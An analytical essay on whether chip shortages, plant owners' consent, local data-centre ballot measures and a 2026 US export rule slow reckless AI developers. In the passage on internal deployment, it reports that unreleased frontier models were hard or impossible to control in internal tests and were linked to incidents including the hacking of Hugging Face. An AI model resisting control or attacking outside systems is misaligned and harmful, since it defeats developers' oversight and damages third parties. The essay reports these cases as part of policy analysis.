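A shortage of chips or electricity can slow AI developers even if no asset owner wants it to. Deployment is reckless when a developer puts a model to use without the tests and safeguards its dangers require. A shortage can delay a well-tested model just as easily as an untested one, so whether it makes AI safer depends largely on which developers it slows.

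### Slowing everyone or only some developers

Suppose two developers finish training similar models in the same month. One tests its model for three months before release, and the other releases at once. A chip shortage that delays both by six months still leaves the careless developer three months ahead, so the careful one faces the same pressure to shorten its tests. If the shortage delayed only the careless developer, the careful one would release three months before it.

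Delaying every developer can still help, because it gives other people time to prepare. Legislators can pass laws, companies can fix weaknesses in their computer systems, and researchers can work out how to control more capable models, though much of that research needs chips too. The table uses made-up figures for a shortage that makes a task take 50% longer.

| Situation | Dangerous abilities arrive | Safeguards arrive | Result |
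|---|---|---|---|
| No shortage | After 24 months | After 30 months | 6 months without safeguards |
| Shortage slows only the development of abilities | After 36 months | After 30 months | Safeguards 6 months early |
| Shortage slows both | After 36 months | After 45 months | 9 months without safeguards |

If the shortage hurts safety research as much as everything else, it makes the gap longer. A developer that runs short of chips decides which work to cut, and its suppliers have no say.

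### TSMC as a brake

In Stratechery, Ben Thompson described TSMC as a brake on the AI boom and traced the chip shortage to the company's flat investment after 2021. That investment fell slightly in 2023 and 2024, just as cloud companies began to spend far more. TSMC raised it by 37% in 2025, to $41 billion, and in January 2026 planned another rise, to $52–56 billion. New plants take two to three years to build, so the earlier caution still limits supply.

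C.C. Wei said he was cautious because he feared building too much. He told investors that he was "very nervous" about whether the demand for AI was real, and that he had spent three or four months questioning his customers and their customers. Thompson thought his caution was rational, since nearly all of a chipmaker's costs go into its plants and don't fall when orders do.

Wei's explanation has nothing to do with the dangers of AI. A chipmaker that worries only about unsold chips will build fastest when developers are making the most money, which may also be when they are in the greatest hurry. It will hold back most after a crash, when AI is probably advancing more slowly anyway.

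TSMC has already become less cautious. By October it planned to invest $60–64 billion in 2026, according to Yicai's *台积电季度净利润创新高* (2026), and it expected to spend well over the previous three years' total in 2026–2028. The midpoint of the 2026 range is 51% above 2025 spending, up from 32% for the range it gave in January. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reported that TSMC kept this budget in October even though it expected higher sales. Investment is still set to grow slightly faster than sales.

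Wei told investors that TSMC had nearly 25 building projects under way and didn't intend to leave business to others, according to Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026). TSMC was also discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, the plant Musk's companies are planning, on the condition that TSMC ran it. Goldman Sachs expected TSMC to invest $85 billion in 2027, and UBS expected $90 billion.

TSMC's extra investment will take time to produce chips. The company expects its second Arizona plant to start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned, and a new plant in Tainan, Taiwan, to follow in the first half of 2028. Wei said in October that the gap between supply and demand was still large, and that he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow because customers kept asking for more. The shortage caused by TSMC's earlier caution will therefore probably last another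 year or two.

It is harder to say how much this has slowed AI. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite estimates that AI processors took 9% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2025 and would take about 60% in 2026 and 90% in 2027. If total output stayed the same, AI companies would get nearly seven times as many of these wafers in 2026 as in 2025, but only 1.5 times as many in 2027 as in 2026. Some of the first jump comes from AI chips moving from older processes. Even so, makers of phones and other devices have absorbed part of the shortage, and by 2027 AI companies will have much less left to take from them. Thompson's brake may therefore slow AI the most shortly before the new plants open.

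### Who gets the chips in a shortage

When scarce chips go to the highest bidder, a careful developer can be at a disadvantage. Suppose a block of chips would let either of two developers earn 100. The careful one would give up 15 by testing its model and releasing it later, so it can bid at most 85. The other can bid up to 100, and gets the chips for a little over 85. The careful developer wins only if its care also brings in money. If customers would pay it 20 more for a tested model, it could bid 105.

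Differences in funding can easily outweigh a difference of this size. A developer with tens of billions of dollars from investors can pay for chips long before the chips bring in any revenue, while a small company with excellent safety practices can't.

Much of the supply never reaches an open auction. Garicano and Saa-Requejo point out that Nvidia and the large cloud companies have multi-year contracts with TSMC and the memory makers, which newcomers can't match in a reasonable time. They also think computing power is worth far more to its buyers than these contract prices.

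A place in the queue is therefore valuable, and it goes to whoever ordered early and could guarantee payment. The developers most willing to sign very large contracts years in advance are probably the ones most confident that AI will advance quickly. Some of them may also be careful. Anthropic, which has some of the largest computing contracts, has delayed work for security reasons, but it got the contracts by promising to pay and did not have to pass a safety test.

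A shortage that keeps newcomers out might make AI safer, because a government can watch five developers more easily than fifty, and five can more easily agree on limits. But it does little to stop those five from racing one another, and the leading companies' public models were only months apart at the end of 2026.

### Deployment that needs an owner's consent

A plant owner can slow deployment more selectively than a chipmaker can, because it decides which model runs on its machines. A chemical company can reject a model that fails its tests and accept one that passes. Each refusal also limits the damage a faulty model can do. If a developer offers such a model to 1,000 plants and the owners of 900 refuse it, it can cause accidents at no more than 100.

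Businesses have been slow to adopt AI agents. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite the *Stanford AI Index 2026*, an annual collection of AI data, which puts agent use at a single-digit percentage of activity in nearly all business functions. Slow adoption would give safety engineers time to find problems while few plants were exposed to them.

However, the figure is weak evidence that the need for owners' consent slows AI down. It covers business functions in general, many of which, such as marketing and accounting, involve no heavy machinery. Garicano and Saa-Requejo attribute slow adoption to the difficulty of reorganising work. If offices where people already work on computers are slow to adopt agents, factories would probably be slow even if every owner were eager. If reorganisation is the main obstacle, adoption will speed up as companies learn how to do it, whether or not the models have become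 safer.

Software reaches users much faster than physical equipment does. A developer can release a model in an afternoon to millions of people, who need only a web browser to use it. One customer's refusal also doesn't stop others from using the model. A bank can reject a model that is good at finding security holes and still be attacked by someone who uses it, whereas a factory that rejects a robot controller at least keeps it out of its own building.

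Developers need no customer's consent to use a model internally. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Mills reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Staff and outside researchers are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

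An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Mills attributes some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents to unreleased models, including the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A manufacturer could not have prevented those incidents by refusing to install the models, because the developers were running them on computers they already had.

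Developers need chips and electricity, but their suppliers generally can't see how the developers use them. To a utility, a dangerous experiment looks much like a few million people using a chatbot. A chip shortage might even encourage internal use. A developer with too few chips to offer a large new model to the public may have plenty to run it for a few thousand of its own staff, who can use it to build the next one.

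Developers themselves caused some of the delays Mills describes, for safety reasons. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. These delays are more selective than a chip shortage, since a company can hold back the model that worries it and release the others. But they depend on the company's willingness to lose money, and several employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

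### Local votes on data centres

Voters and governments can also use physical assets to slow AI, and both did so in the United States in November 2026. On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres. Some of these measures would have helped data centres, although CNBC, quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), described them all as restrictions. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted 27 approved measures that limited or opposed data centres and 13 defeated measures that would have allowed or supported them. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement.

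The approved measures included five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Eleven of the 17 bans were in Ohio, where AEP Ohio had already made new data centres accept strict terms for a grid connection. Nine of the 41 votes were non-binding.

Opponents had also won all six earlier votes in 2026. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) lists four more votes for December. Two of them, in Clarksville, Arkansas, concern up to $55 billion in bonds for a single project but don't directly decide whether anyone may build it.

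A company blocked by a local ban can apply to build in another town. Bans are therefore likely to reduce the country's total computing power much less than their number suggests, unless so many towns refuse that good sites run out. Bans also make existing data centres more valuable. A developer that already has plenty of computing power may lose little, while a newcomer has to look harder for a site or pay more rent.

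The rules that voters approved depend on size and cost. In Grove City, Ohio, a development now needs voters' approval if it would cover over 50 acres, draw over 20 megawatts or use over half a million gallons of water a day. In Janesville, Wisconsin, a data centre proposed for one particular site needs voters' approval if it would cost more than $450 million. A company that tests its models thoroughly needs about as much land, power and water as one that doesn't, so these rules would slow both equally.

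Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, reported that voters were concerned about electricity costs, land use, local control and the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure. The last concern is the closest to a worry about AI safety, but people can dislike rapid building without having a view on how developers should test their models.

A town that did care about testing would find it hard to enforce a safety term. The company that owns the building may rent computers to many customers, who can change from month to month. If the town turned away a reckless developer, the developer could train its model elsewhere and still offer it to everyone in the town.

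### The licence rule on rented chips

The US government can slow particular developers by controlling where advanced American chips go. It restricted sales to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent this.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide significant computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such a customer after buying the chips. Operators that already served these customers have 90 days to get a licence.

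"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chips' combined speed, in one data centre or several linked ones. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 processor, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the limit. The Colossus 1 supercomputer has almost 300 times that many processors. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026) concluded in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that the threshold covers almost any AI data centre.

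Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi, usually leaves about six months between major releases. People familiar with the company told Reuters that it expected that gap to grow to a year or longer if it lost all its overseas computing power (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had hoped to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, by the end of 2026, but one source said the rule could delay it until early 2027 or later.

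These forecasts came from unnamed people in the week after the rule took effect, and the one for Moonshot assumes that it loses access entirely. Z.AI was behind schedule partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Reuters warned in *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) that distillation could weaken the chip restrictions by letting Chinese developers draw on their American rivals' abilities. The restrictions should therefore work better when American developers also protect their models.

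Shortages also give developers a reason to do more with fewer chips. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three to four times as large.

*B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reported that Asian data centres were offering customers in the United States and Western Europe the computing power that Chinese companies can't rent. The price of renting a B300, Nvidia's top processor, fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. That was still 58% more than a year earlier, so the shortage was far from over, but the rule seems to have made computing power slightly cheaper for everyone it doesn't restrict. On Shenzhen's grey market, a server with B300s cost up to $3.4 million, which gives smugglers a strong incentive.

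The rule selects developers by where they have their headquarters. The Commerce Department bureau that runs US export controls gave national security as the rule's purpose and did not mention how developers test their models (BIS, 2026). Chinese developers need the same licence whether or not they are careful. American developers don't need one, and even careless ones may now find chips easier to rent.

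The government could use export licences to target unsafe conduct more easily than a town could use building permits. It could grant licences only for customers that pass an independent safety test, and withdraw them if those customers stop testing. The rule already requires exporters and data centres to find out who will use the chips. But export controls don't cover American developers that use American data centres, and the strongest models come from those developers. Covering them would probably require a new law.

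The present rule could also weaken factory owners. Moonshot and Z.AI make some of the best open-weight models, which owners can use as a fallback. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best closed models when Moonshot published its weights. If each new Kimi started that far behind and Moonshot released one every six months, the newest would be about five months behind on average. With a year between releases, it would be about eight months behind, although other open-weight developers, such as Amazon, might fill part of the gap.

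Some people would welcome fewer powerful open-weight models, since nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. But having fewer of these models would also leave a manufacturer with a worse fallback, making it less able to insist on a safety test from OpenAI or Anthropic.
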